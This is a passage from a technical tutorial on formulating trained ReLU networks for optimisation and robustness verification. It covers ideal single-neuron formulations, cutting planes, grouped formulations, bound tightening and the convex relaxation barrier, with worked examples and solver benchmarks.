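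The bracket on the right of the test is the i-th coordinate of a point on the diagonal from Ľ to Ŭ, at a fraction z of the way. It helps to measure each input on the same scale. Let s_i = (x_i − Ľ_i)/(Ŭ_i − Ľ_i), which is 0 at Ľ_i and 1 at Ŭ_i. The test then says that input i belongs in I when s_i < z, and the complete upper bound becomes

y ≤ lz + Σ_i w_i(Ŭ_i − Ľ_i)·min(s_i, z).

If all the s_i are at least z, or all are at most z, the best I is either empty or contains every input, and big-M is as tight as the ideal formulation. A new cut can help only when some inputs are further along the diagonal than z and others are not as far along. This fits the earlier finding that the triangle relaxation is exact on the diagonal and worst at corners away from it.

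In the running example, take the false point x = (1, 0), y = 0.25, z = 0.5. The diagonal point is (0.5, 0.5). Input 1 is above it and input 2 below it, so I = {2}, and the inequality is

y ≤ x2 − 0.5z.

The inequality for the subset {2} has a right-hand side of −0.25, so y = 0.25 violates it by 0.5. The right-hand sides for the other three subsets are 0.25 (empty), 0.75 ({1}) and 0.25 ({1, 2}), so the point satisfies their inequalities. Adding the violated cut also tightens the bound from the previous section, where the big-M relaxation gave 1.5 for the maximum of 2y + x1 − x2. Together, the cut and y ≤ 0.5z imply 2y ≤ x2, so the objective is at most x1, and the linear program returns the true maximum of 1 without branching.

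The cut is just as effective in the earlier example, where the neuron sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ. At the corner (γ, −γ, …, γ, −γ) with z = ½, big-M allows an output of γn/2 instead of 0. The diagonal point is the origin, so the separation rule puts the n/2 negative entries into I. Each of them contributes −γ + γ/2 = −γ/2, and each positive entry contributes γ/2. The total is 0, so this one inequality removes the whole error.

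Anderson and colleagues suggest starting from big-M, solving the relaxation, running the separation routine on each neuron and adding any cuts it finds. The family can miss valid inequalities when the solver has better bounds on the pre-activation than the box provides, for example from linear programs over earlier layers. Suppose we know that x1 + x2 never exceeds 1.8 in the running example. Then u = 0.3 and y ≤ 0.3z is valid, but the family's inequality with I empty is still y ≤ 0.5z. Huchette and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the tightened big-M constraints and adding cuts from the family to them. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) sets up the relaxation this way, listing the two big-M constraints separately from the subset inequalities.

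### The general construction behind it

In the journal version of their work, Anderson and colleagues obtain the ReLU as a special case of a larger class, the maximum of d affine functions

y = max_k (w^k·x + b^k), k = 1, …, d,

over a bounded polyhedron D. The ReLU has d = 2, with 0 as the second function. Each function has its own binary variable z_k, and exactly one of them equals 1.

The construction starts from the *Cayley embedding*, which labels every point of the graph with the unit vector of the function that attains the maximum there, then takes the convex hull of the labelled points. Every corner of this hull is a labelled point, so its label is binary and the formulation is ideal. The hard part is writing down the inequalities that describe the hull.

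For given x and z, the highest y in the hull is the value of a linear program that splits x into d copies, one per function. Linear programming duality turns this into a family of inequalities, one for every vector α of n real numbers:

y ≤ α·x + Σ_k z_k·(b^k + max (w^k − α)·x^k),

where each maximum runs over the points x^k of D at which function k is the largest. We can pick any slopes α for the inputs, and the maxima then give the smallest coefficients on z that keep the inequality valid. There are infinitely many choices of α. Finding a violated inequality takes a subgradient method, an iterative search that here solves linear programs at every step.

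Anderson and colleagues simplify this in two ways. The first is to let each x^k range over all of D, which is much easier when D is a box, and to keep only the plain lower bounds y ≥ w^k·x + b^k. This formulation is hereditarily sharp for every d, because fixing some z_k at 0 removes its copy and leaves the same formulation for the remaining functions. For d = 2 it is also ideal because, as with the ReLU, the condition on each copy becomes an ordinary lower bound on y, so dropping it from the copies does not weaken the formulation.

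With three functions this can fail. An example is max(1 − x, 0, x − 2), from one of their illustrations, on the interval from 0 to 3, with weight ½ on each of the outer functions. The first function is largest between 0 and 1 and the third between 2 and 3, so x = 1 can only be the average of 0 and 2. The corresponding output is ½·1 + ½·0 = 0.5. The simplified formulation also accepts y = 0 with these weights. The formulation is still sharp, since 0 is the correct output at x = 1, but the weights are wrong because they give weight 0 to the middle function, which attains the maximum there.

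The second simplification applies when D is a product of simplices, where a simplex is a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A box is such a product, because each x_i is a mixture of its two end values. Finding the best α then becomes a *transportation problem* for each simplex, which is the problem of shipping goods from suppliers to customers at the greatest total profit. For a box, the suppliers are the two end values of x_i, and their supplies are the shares of the mixture. The customers are the d functions, with demands z_1, …, z_d, and a unit shipped from end value v to function k earns w_i^k·v. For the ReLU, the only decision is how much of Ŭ_i's share s_i to send to the active function, whose demand is z. It is best to send as much as possible, which is min(s_i, z), the same minimum as in the bound above.

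### Maximum, leaky ReLU and one-hot inputs

For the maximum of d functions over a box, an inequality arises from each way of assigning one function I(i) to each input i:

y ≤ Σ_i (w_i^{I(i)}·x_i + Σ_k m_{i,k}·z_k) + Σ_k b^k z_k,

where m_{i,k} is the larger of (w_i^k − w_i^{I(i)})L_i and (w_i^k − w_i^{I(i)})U_i. There are d^n assignments. Again we can minimise the right-hand side separately for each input, which takes time proportional to nd if the weights have been sorted beforehand. Networks for image classification often contain such maxima in the form of max pooling, which outputs the largest value in a small window, typically with d = 4 or d = 9.

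Assigning the same function to every input gives d inequalities that form a correct big-M formulation on their own. Anderson and colleagues point out that this formulation can be much stronger than that of Tjeng and colleagues, who subtract the smallest value of one function from the largest value of another even if the two values occur at different points. For example, on [−1, 1], 2x exceeds x by at most 1, but the largest value of 2x minus the smallest value of x is 3.

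The *leaky ReLU* outputs max(av, v) for a pre-activation v and a small constant a between 0 and 1, so a negative pre-activation shrinks instead of becoming 0. Anderson and colleagues derive its ideal formulation from the general result, but there is also a shortcut. Since

max(av, v) = av + (1 − a)·max(0, v),

the output of a leaky ReLU is a linear function of the inputs and of an ordinary ReLU's output. We can take each inequality of the ReLU family, multiply its right-hand side by 1 − a and add a·f(x). This reproduces their formula, and the facets and the linear-time separation carry over.

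*One-hot encoding* represents a category by a vector with a single 1. For example, a position in a DNA sequence becomes four numbers, one per letter. If several such features enter a neuron, the input domain is a product of simplices with more than two components each. Anderson and colleagues give an ideal formulation for this case too. It has one inequality for each way of choosing a component from every simplex, so a sequence of n letters has 4^n inequalities. To find a violated inequality, the routine fills the active share z of each feature with the components of highest weight first. Sorting the weights once, or using a weighted-median algorithm, keeps the time linear in the total number of components.

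Suppose the four letters at one position have weights 0, 1, 2 and 4, the relaxed input is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and z = 0.5. The active share includes all 0.1 of the letter with weight 4, all 0.2 of the letter with weight 2 and 0.2 of the letter with weight 1, so this position can contribute at most 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0. The box formulation, which ignores that the components add up to 1, gives a bound of 1.1 because it also allows the remaining 0.1 of the letter with weight 1 into the active share.

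The formulation is ideal for inputs that range over the continuous simplices, but not necessarily for actual one-hot inputs, which are binary. If x1 and x2 in the running example could only be 0 or 1, the inequality y ≥ 0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) would also be valid. The formulation doesn't imply this inequality, since it allows y = 0 at (1, 0.5), where the inequality requires y ≥ 0.25. Restricting the inputs to binary values wouldn't tighten the upper bounds, because the ReLU is convex and the highest mixtures of its outputs therefore use only corners of the domain.

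Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, go beyond piecewise linear functions by computing the convex hull of input and output over a box for any activation that is convex or "S-shaped", meaning convex up to some point and concave after it, like the logistic function. With one input, the upper boundary is a straight line from the left end to a *tie point* and then follows the curve. With n inputs, if the pre-activation is past the tie point, the upper boundary is the function itself. If it isn't, they stretch the input away from Ľ until one coordinate reaches its upper end. If the stretched input is past the tie point, the straight line applies. Otherwise they solve the same problem on that side of the box, with one input fewer, and interpolate linearly back to Ľ. This takes at most n one-dimensional computations. The result is a relaxation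 in x and y only, since a smooth curve has no finite set of linear pieces to select with binary variables.

### What the result assumes

The formulation of Anderson and colleagues requires finite bounds on every input. It also assumes that each affine function is strictly the largest somewhere in the domain, which for a ReLU means that the neuron is unstable. Checking this over a box takes linear time. If the assumption fails, the inequalities are still valid but some may be redundant.

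The box is the more restrictive assumption. It is exact in the first hidden layer of a verification problem, but in later layers it usually contains combinations of inputs that the network cannot produce. In the earlier example with inputs max(0, t) and max(0, −t), the neuron always outputs 0, yet the ideal formulation over the unit square has a corner at the input (1, 1) with output 0.5. No valid inequality for this neuron over this box can remove that corner, because the neuron would output 0.5 if it received (1, 1).

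Anderson and colleagues warn that combining ideal formulations of single neurons need not give an ideal formulation of the network. Huchette and colleagues say that it generally will not, because a neuron is a choice between two alternatives, while a network is a choice between exponentially many, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. The reason to use ideal neurons in a network is therefore practical. According to Anderson and colleagues, when formulations are of similar size, combining the stronger ones usually makes the whole model faster to solve.

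## Cuts and partial hulls inside a mixed-integer solver

Anderson and colleagues tested cuts from the ideal formulation on verification problems with MNIST digits, and the solver became much faster. Later experiments on other networks gave mixed results.

### The MNIST test

Anderson and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture. The first layer is convolutional and has 676 ReLUs, each connected to a patch of 4 × 4 pixels. A second convolutional layer without ReLUs follows, then 16 more ReLUs and the ten logits. They trained the first network in the usual way and the second with *L1 regularisation*, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so pushes weights towards zero. Both classify at least 97% of the test images correctly.

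For each network, they drew 100 test images at random, picked a random wrong class for each, and maximised the wrong logit minus the right one over all perturbations of at most ε = 0.1 per pixel. They ran the commercial solver Gurobi 7.5.2 on one thread for up to 30 minutes per instance, and measured how long it took to prove the exact maximum, not just its sign.

| Formulation | Standard training: time | Gap | L1 regularisation: time | Gap |
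|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with cuts from the ideal formulation, Gurobi's own cuts off | 174 s | 0.53% | 9 s | 0% |
| Big-M, Gurobi's default settings | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 435 s | 1.80% |
| Big-M without any cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 1,646 s | 21.52% |
| Extended formulation, Gurobi's default settings | 890 s | 1.26% | 1,120 s | 3.00% |

The gap is the relative distance between the best solution and the best bound when the solver stops. All figures are *shifted geometric means*. For the times, this means adding 10 seconds to each, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting 10 seconds. If one instance takes 10 seconds and another 1,800, the arithmetic mean is 905 seconds, almost all of it from the slow one, while the shifted geometric mean is 180 seconds. The shift keeps instances that take a fraction of a second from pulling the mean down too far.

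An instance that reaches the time limit counts as 1,800 seconds, although it would have taken longer, so the averages understate the slow methods' solve times. On the first network, big-M with default settings timed out on 79 of the 100 instances and the extended formulation on only 19, a much larger difference than their average times suggest. The sevenfold advantage of the cuts over big-M is therefore probably an underestimate. On the second network, the cuts were the fastest method on every instance. They solved 69 instances in under 10 seconds and every instance in under two minutes, while big-M with default settings solved 70 within the 30-minute limit.

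Anderson and colleagues attribute the first network's greater difficulty largely to its weights, almost none of which are zero. Sparse weights give shorter constraints, and the linear algebra inside a solver exploits the zeros. Fang and Serra cite a 2014 study by Walter, who found that adding a few dense constraints to a model slowed solvers significantly. But even in the second network, trained with L1 regularisation, only 4% of the weights are zero, up from 0.3% in the first. The share of stable neurons rose far more, from 27.8% to 73.1%, because smaller weights also narrow the range of the pre-activation. This leaves about 500 binary variables in the first network and 186 in the second, a difference that probably matters more than the zeros. The extended formulation was no faster on the second network despite the same reduction in binary variables, so the size of its linear programs may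 be slowing it down.

The comparison with default big-M changes two things at once, since it adds the new cuts and removes Gurobi's own. Big-M without any cuts is the cleaner baseline, and against it the new cuts reduce the average time from 1,800 to 174 seconds on one network and from 1,646 to 9 seconds on the other. However, no run combined the new cuts with Gurobi's, so we can't tell whether the two would complement each other. The test also used an old version of the solver and two small networks.

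The architecture may also favour the cuts, since 676 of the 692 ReLUs are in the first layer, the only layer where the box is exact.

### When to look for cuts

A user can add cuts to a commercial solver through a *callback*, a function that the solver runs at certain points of its search. Anderson and colleagues did this with Gurobi. The user has little control over when separation happens, but Gurobi's own routines manage the added cuts.

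Separation takes little time, but solving the enlarged linear program afterwards takes longer. One round can add a constraint for every unstable neuron, and each constraint has a coefficient for every input in the set I. The cuts also help less deeper in the search, because the solver has fixed more neurons as active or inactive by then, and big-M is already exact for those.

It therefore makes sense to separate cuts rarely. According to Tsay and colleagues, Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) found the best balance between computational effort and tightening when they added cuts at fewer than 0.025% of the branch-and-bound nodes. When Tsay and colleagues varied the frequency on networks with two layers of 100 ReLUs, cuts from callbacks improved performance only at relatively low frequencies, if at all.

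One can also add cuts only once, before the search begins, instead of using a callback. This lets Gurobi's preprocessing work on the cuts too. Tsay and colleagues solved the first linear program, added the most violated inequality for each neuron, and passed the enlarged model to Gurobi 9.1 with a one-hour limit. When they looked for the worst perturbation on a convolutional MNIST network, big-M solved 91 instances with the cuts and 68 without. On a network with two layers of 100 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the number solved fell from 62 to 45 with the cuts. They also ran eight sets of verification problems, where the solver could stop once it had determined the sign of the maximum. The cuts didn't increase the number solved in any of these sets, and the total fell from 451 to 405.

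These results are hard to reconcile with the large speedups in the earlier test. Tsay and colleagues used a newer solver with its built-in cuts enabled, added only one round of new cuts, and in the verification problems had already tightened the neurons' bounds with linear programs. Their networks also have more ReLUs beyond the first layer. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, and neither set of experiments isolates their effects.

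### Grouping the inputs

The formulations of Tsay and colleagues, with one copy for each of N groups of inputs, are a different compromise, because they fix the strength of the relaxation in advance. Let g_k be the sum of w_i x_i over group k, with bounds l_k ≤ g_k ≤ u_k, and let g_k^on be its active part. The formulation is

- y = Σ_k g_k^on + bz and y ≥ 0
- Σ_k (g_k − g_k^on) + b(1 − z) ≤ 0
- l_k(1 − z) ≤ g_k − g_k^on ≤ u_k(1 − z)
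- l_k z ≤ g_k^on ≤ u_k z

with z either 0 or 1. It needs N extra continuous variables per neuron instead of n. Between the extremes of big-M (one group) and the single-neuron hull (one group per input), splitting a group always makes the relaxation strictly tighter if the bounds come from interval arithmetic.

The choice of groups can matter as much as their number. Tsay and colleagues consider four inputs between 0 and 1 with weights 1, 1, 100 and 100, for which the upper bound on y is bz + Σ_k min(g_k, u_k z). At the input (0, 0, 1, 0) with z = 0.5, the ideal formulation gives y ≤ 50 + b/2. Putting the two inputs of weight 1 in one group and the two of weight 100 in the other gives a bound of 100 + b/2, no better than big-M. Pairing each input of weight 100 with one of weight 1 gives 50.5 + b/2, almost the ideal value.

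Mixed groups seem better here only because there are as many groups as heavy inputs. A real neuron may have hundreds of inputs and only two or four groups. Tsay and colleagues argue that it is then better to group inputs with similar weights, so that much heavier inputs don't obscure the effect of lighter ones. Their *equal-size* rule sorts the weights and cuts the list into N parts of equal length. Their *equal-range* rule divides the range of the weights into intervals, after setting aside the most extreme 5% at each end. With either rule, the solver solved more instances than with random groups or groups that deliberately mixed large and small weights. With tightened bounds, the poorly chosen groups did worse than big-M.

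Sorting by weight may also help because, if about half the weights are negative, two equal-size groups roughly separate the negative weights from the positive ones. Most pixels of an MNIST image are black, with value 0. If the box for such a pixel starts at 0, the pixel is at Ľ_i when its weight is positive and at Ŭ_i when its weight is negative. For fractional z, the separation rule therefore puts black pixels into I only when their weights are positive. The two-group formulation already includes the inequality for the set of all positive weights, which is close to the cut a callback would find.

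Tsay and colleagues tested the formulation with equal-size groups on three tasks: finding the worst perturbation when the total change over all pixels is limited, ordinary verification with a limit on the change to each pixel, and finding the smallest total change that produces a given wrong class. The table shows some of the results, with the number of instances solved within an hour followed by the mean time.

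| Task and network | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perturbation, MNIST, two layers of 100 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| Worst perturbation, CIFAR-10, two layers of 100 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
| Verification, MNIST, smaller convolutional network, ε = 0.075 | 30 (633 s) | 52 (140 s) | 42 (282 s) |
| Verification, CIFAR-10, larger convolutional network, ε = 0.01 | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |
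| Smallest perturbation, MNIST, two layers of 50 | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (167 s) |

The times are arithmetic means over the instances that all three formulations solved, so they include no timeouts and are not comparable with the averages of Anderson and colleagues. Over all 19 problem sets, the formulation with two groups solved 1,251 instances, about 24% more than the 1,008 solved with big-M. It solved at least as many instances as big-M in every set, while the formulation with four groups sometimes solved fewer, as the fourth row shows.

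Adding more groups soon stops helping. On the MNIST network in the first row, the solver solved 45 instances with five groups, 31 with ten and 22 with twenty, although the relaxation gets tighter each time. With ten or more groups, the results are worse than with plain big-M. This is more evidence that the full single-neuron hull requires too much computation for an ordinary solver when the model includes the whole description from the start.

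The same experiment compares two ways of writing the same relaxation. One adds copies of the group sums as variables, and the other uses no extra variables but needs 2^N inequalities per neuron for N groups. The version with copies solved 59 instances with two groups and 45 with five, while the version without them solved 41 and 7. With ten groups, the version without copies solved none, and with twenty, or about a million inequalities per neuron, the computer could not build the model. A few copied variables per neuron worked better here than the dense constraints that replace them, contrary to the folklore that copied variables slow solvers down.

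The idea also applies outside neural networks. A ReLU is a choice between two alternatives, each with linear constraints, and one can split the sums in any such constraints into groups. Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay had already proposed intermediate relaxations for general choices of this kind. Both of the ReLU's alternatives contain the same sum, so they can share the same groups, and the formulation needs fewer extra variables than in the general case. According to Fang and Serra, Kronqvist and colleagues (2026) generalise the formulations of Tsay and colleagues. The general versions are called *P-split* formulations, after the number P of parts.

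### Tighter bounds strengthen every formulation

All these formulations contain bounds, and tighter bounds improve all of them. The bounds are the constants l and u in big-M, and the ends of each input's range in the ideal formulation. There, each input contributes the smaller of w_i(x_i − Ľ_i(1 − z)) and w_iŬ_i z to the upper bound on y. Narrowing an input's range cannot lower w_iĽ_i or raise w_iŬ_i, so neither term can grow.

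Suppose we learn that x1 is at most 0.8 in the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square. At the input (0.5, 0.5), big-M and the single-neuron hull both allowed outputs up to 0.25, and no cut for this neuron could lower that limit. The new bound reduces u from 0.5 to 0.3. Big-M then allows outputs up to 0.167, and the hull up to 0.15.

Computing such bounds with linear programs is usually called *optimisation-based bound tightening*. Tsay and colleagues also use it to bound the group sums, and these bounds can capture dependencies that the box misses. In the earlier example with inputs max(0, t) and max(0, −t), the box allows a sum of 2. If both inputs are in the same group, the linear program for their sum gives the true maximum of 1. A formulation with one group is then tighter than the ideal formulation over the box.

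Tsay and colleagues found that bound tightening greatly improved the performance of every formulation in their experiments. They also found it worthwhile to compute bounds on the complete sum, whatever the number of groups. With N groups, where N is at least two, this takes 2N + 2 linear programs per neuron, so a convolutional network with 3,604 ReLUs and two groups per neuron needs up to 21,624. They stopped each program after five seconds and used interval bounds if it had not finished. The programs within a layer don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel, whereas branch and bound is much harder to parallelize well.

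*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* states that the computation needed to solve these linear programs scales badly with network size. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* notes, however, that the big-M constants can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Fang and Serra list nine studies from 2017 to 2024 that seek a compromise between the quality of the bounds and the time to compute them.

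Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, use more computation to obtain the bounds, solving small mixed-integer programs instead of linear ones. To bound each neuron in turn, they keep binary variables for a few important ReLUs in the earlier layers and relax the rest. They choose these ReLUs by solving a single linear program and estimating from its solution how much the bound would improve if a given ReLU were exact. For the same accuracy, this selection needs about one-sixth as many binary variables as an earlier method that used only the weights.

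Such a shortcut is attractive because the full big-M model is slow to solve. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, with ε = 0.026 and a limit of 10,000 seconds, the full model verified 40% of the images and took 6,100 seconds on average. Attacks succeeded on about 10%, so half of the images remained undecided. The bound-propagation verifier α,β-CROWN also verified 40%, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Liao and colleagues first run α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images, then apply their small programs to the rest. On six networks that are hard to verify, this reduced the undecided share from 20–58% to 8–15% and took roughly one to seven minutes per image on average.

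### What modellers use

Despite these alternatives, big-M was still the usual choice in 2026. Fang and Serra teach it in their October 2026 tutorial and point to packages such as OMLT, PySCIPOpt-ML and Gurobi Machine Learning.

Fang and Serra compare formulations of ReLU networks with those of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In one classic formulation of that problem, the number of constraints grows only quadratically with the number of cities, but the relaxation is very weak. Another has exponentially many constraints and a much stronger relaxation, and solvers handle it faster. They write that big-M is the ReLU counterpart of the weak formulation, and that the strong one has no practical equivalent for ReLU networks.

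Like the strong travelling salesman constraints, the ideal formulation of a neuron has exponentially many inequalities and fast separation. But its inequalities involve only that neuron and the box around its inputs, whereas the travelling salesman constraints apply to sets of cities of any size, so they can rule out faults in a large part of the tour.

Much recent work therefore changes the network instead of the formulation. *Pruning* removes weights or whole neurons after training. The pruning study cited above proves that setting weights to zero never widens the interval bounds if the other weights stay the same. The width of a pre-activation's interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and a ReLU can't widen an interval. Retraining after pruning can in principle widen the bounds again, but in experiments with more than 1,000 networks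 they usually stayed tighter, and optimisation became 10 to 10,000 times faster.

Pruning doesn't have to make predictions worse, either. Among Fang and Serra's networks with two layers of 500 to 1,000 neurons, those with the best accuracy for their size had 80% or 90% of their weights pruned.

Other methods change the network itself. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* adds penalties during training for wide bounds, for unstable neurons and for the gap between the network's output and its LP relaxation at the training points. The penalties reduced solution times by up to four orders of magnitude while the networks' accuracy remained competitive. The region-reduction method works on a trained network. It shifts biases to make nearly stable neurons stable and merges neurons with similar activation patterns. On a chemical engineering problem with three embedded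 networks, it cut computing time by 40% to 50%, with solutions within 1% of the reference.

An engineer who trained the network only to approximate a formula can modify it in these ways, but someone who has to verify a given network can't, because a proof about the pruned network doesn't carry over to the original. For larger networks, verifiers therefore tend to replace the general-purpose solver with specialised bounding methods that run on graphics processors.

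Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, give up the guarantee of an optimal solution instead. An earlier method, which they call LP Walk, solves a linear program over one affine piece of the network, steps just across the boundary into the next piece and repeats. Their own method takes gradient steps, which require even less computation, and restarts near the best input found so far when progress stalls. It does worse than the other local search methods on small networks, matches them as the networks grow, and then does better. It finds good inputs but doesn't bound how much better the best one could be, so it can improve a design but can't certify robustness.

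## Stronger neuron bounds from the hull without a binary variable

The cuts in the previous section were used in a solver that branches on binary variables. Most incomplete verifiers have no binary variables, and until 2020 most of them relied on the triangle relaxation.

### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much precision is lost by relaxing each ReLU to its triangle. They considered all methods that relax one layer at a time and use only an interval for each pre-activation. The tightest such relaxation of a ReLU is the triangle. This class includes CROWN, DeepPoly and the older Fast-Lin, which encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines. These three methods use only one upper and one lower line per neuron, so none of them can give tighter bounds than a linear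 program that uses the full triangle at every neuron.

The class also includes verifiers that work with the dual problem. They attach a multiplier to each equation that links one layer to the next and move these equations into the objective. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for good ones. Salman and colleagues proved that using the exact ReLUs instead of their relaxations doesn't improve these bounds. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem splits into a separate one for each neuron, which optimises a linear function of the neuron's pre-activation and output. This function has the same optimal value over the bent line of the ReLU as over the triangle.

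No method in this class can therefore give a tighter bound than the full triangles do when l and u for each neuron are computed as tightly as the same relaxation allows. Salman and colleagues call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*. Reaching it requires solving two linear programs per neuron for every image. Their experiments used more than 22 CPU-years, split into about 100 million small jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

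One experiment bounded the *robust error*, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound on this share and a verifier gives an upper bound. The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier had an hour per image. The last column shows results from a fast method that uses only part of the triangle.

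| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact verifier (upper bound) | Full triangles (upper bound) | Fast method (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.05 | 6.06% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the normally trained network, the full triangles leave 26.41% of the images uncertified, although at most 13.48% are vulnerable or misclassified. The relaxation therefore causes about half of the failures. The gap is small in the last row because training used a relaxation of this kind and so produced a network on which it works well.

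A second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify, on ten images per dataset. For a small convolutional MNIST network with normal training, the fast method certified an average radius of 0.015 and the full triangles 0.019, while the attack needed 0.053. Across the MNIST networks without special training for certification, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. Because an attack can miss the nearest adversarial example, this ratio, unlike the comparison with the exact verifier, may overstate the true gap.

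Salman and colleagues conclude that faster or more precise versions of the same relaxation will not close the gap. They also list methods outside this class: semidefinite relaxations, which can relate neurons within a layer to each other; branching methods; and the work of Anderson and colleagues, which relaxes a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it.

### Leaving out the pre-activation

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) takes up the last of these options. It calls the pre-activation variable a "devil in disguise". The barrier applies to every relaxation that describes a neuron only through f(x) and y. Substituting w·x + b for the pre-activation variable before taking the convex hull gives the single-neuron hull in x and y, to which the barrier does not apply.

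Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call this a single-neuron relaxation because it involves only one ReLU. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) and *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, instead list it under multi-neuron relaxations because it handles several inputs jointly.

We can obtain the hull from the ideal formulation by letting z take any value between 0 and 1. This gives exactly the same bounds and adds one variable per neuron, which a linear program can handle. Bound propagation is harder to adapt because it needs an upper bound on y in terms of the neuron's inputs alone, so we have to eliminate z.

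### Eliminating z

For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation at the corner of the box where the inputs in I are at Ľ_i and all others are at Ŭ_i:

ℓ(I) = Σ_{i∈I} w_iĽ_i + Σ_{i∉I} w_iŬ_i + b.

If I is empty, ℓ(I) is u, and if I contains every input, it is l. Adding input i to I lowers ℓ(I) by w_i(Ŭ_i − Ľ_i), which is positive for every non-zero weight. With this notation, the 2^n upper bounds of the ideal formulation take a simpler form:

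y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − Ľ_i) + ℓ(I)·z.

A pair (x, y) satisfies the upper bounds of the hull if these inequalities all hold for some z between 0 and 1. For a fixed x, each right-hand side is a straight line in z with slope ℓ(I). The minimum of these lines is a concave function of z that bounds y from above. We want the z that maximizes this function.

The separation rule from the ideal formulation gives the lowest line at each z. Its set I contains the inputs with s_i < z, where s_i = (x_i − Ľ_i)/(Ŭ_i − Ľ_i) is the position of x_i between Ľ_i and Ŭ_i, as a fraction of the distance from Ľ_i. Near z = 0, I is empty and the line's slope ℓ(I) is u, which is positive. As z increases, inputs enter I in order of s_i, and each one lowers the slope until I contains them all and the slope is l, which is negative. There is therefore an input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 just before h enters and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0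 afterwards. The minimum over the lines, as a function of z, peaks at z = s_h. Substituting this value into the line for I gives the upper bound without z.

Theorem 1 of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues states the result. For an unstable neuron, the single-neuron hull consists of all (x, y) with x in [L, U], y ≥ 0, y ≥ f(x) and

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} w_i(x_i − Ľ_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − Ľ_h)/(Ŭ_h − Ľ_h)

for every pair (I, h) with ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0.

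Each inequality holds for all inputs in the box, although we derived it from inputs with a particular order of the s_i. The line for I has nonnegative slope and the line for I ∪ {h} has negative slope, so some weighted average of the two has slope 0. That average is the inequality for (I, h), which is valid because a weighted average of two valid inequalities is valid.

In the running example, f(x) = x1 + x2 − 1.5 on the unit square, the values are ℓ(∅) = 0.5, ℓ({1}) = ℓ({2}) = −0.5 and ℓ({1, 2}) = −1.5. Only the empty set has a non-negative value, so the pairs are (∅, 1) and (∅, 2), and the upper bounds are

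y ≤ 0.5·x1 and y ≤ 0.5·x2.

We found the same two bounds directly when measuring the gap of the big-M formulation.

The other earlier example was the sum of n inputs between −γ and γ, with n even. Here ℓ(I) = γ(n − 2|I|), which is 0 when I contains half of the inputs, so the term with h vanishes. In the hull, y is therefore at most the sum of x_i + γ over any n/2 inputs. The strongest of these bounds uses the n/2 smallest inputs, whereas the triangle's upper bound is half the sum of x_i + γ over all inputs.

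### A second proof, by walking along the edges

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a geometric proof. It uses the routes from corner Ľ to corner Ŭ that change one input at a time from Ľ_i to Ŭ_i. There are n! such routes, one for each order of the inputs. The n + 1 corners on each route span a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions), and together these simplices fill the box. In the running example, they are the two halves of the square on either side of the diagonal.

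The hull's upper surface over each simplex is the flat piece through the neuron's outputs at its corners. This follows because the ReLU neuron satisfies a reversed form of *submodularity* at the corners of the box, meaning that moving an input towards Ŭ_i raises the output by at least as much if other inputs have already moved. The argument needs only a convex activation function, so the same construction works for convex functions other than the ReLU.

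For the ReLU, many routes lead to the same inequality. The output stays at 0 while the first inputs change, rises to ℓ(I) when input h changes, and then rises by w_i(Ŭ_i − Ľ_i) for each remaining input i in I. Reordering the inputs before h, or those after it, doesn't change the inequality, which depends only on which input activates the neuron and which inputs change after it.

Each pair (I, h) thus corresponds to one edge of the box along which the neuron switches from inactive to active. For n non-zero weights, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the number of such edges is at least n and at most ⌈n/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient "n choose ⌈n/2⌉", and that both limits can be reached. For example, if a neuron has 16 inputs between 0 and 1, all with weight 1, and b = −15.5, it is active at only one corner and there are 16 upper bounds. If b = −7.5, it is active at the corners with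 at least eight ones, and there are 102,960 upper bounds. The ideal formulation with z always needs 65,536 for 16 inputs, so eliminating z can greatly shorten the list or make it somewhat longer.

### Finding the violated inequality

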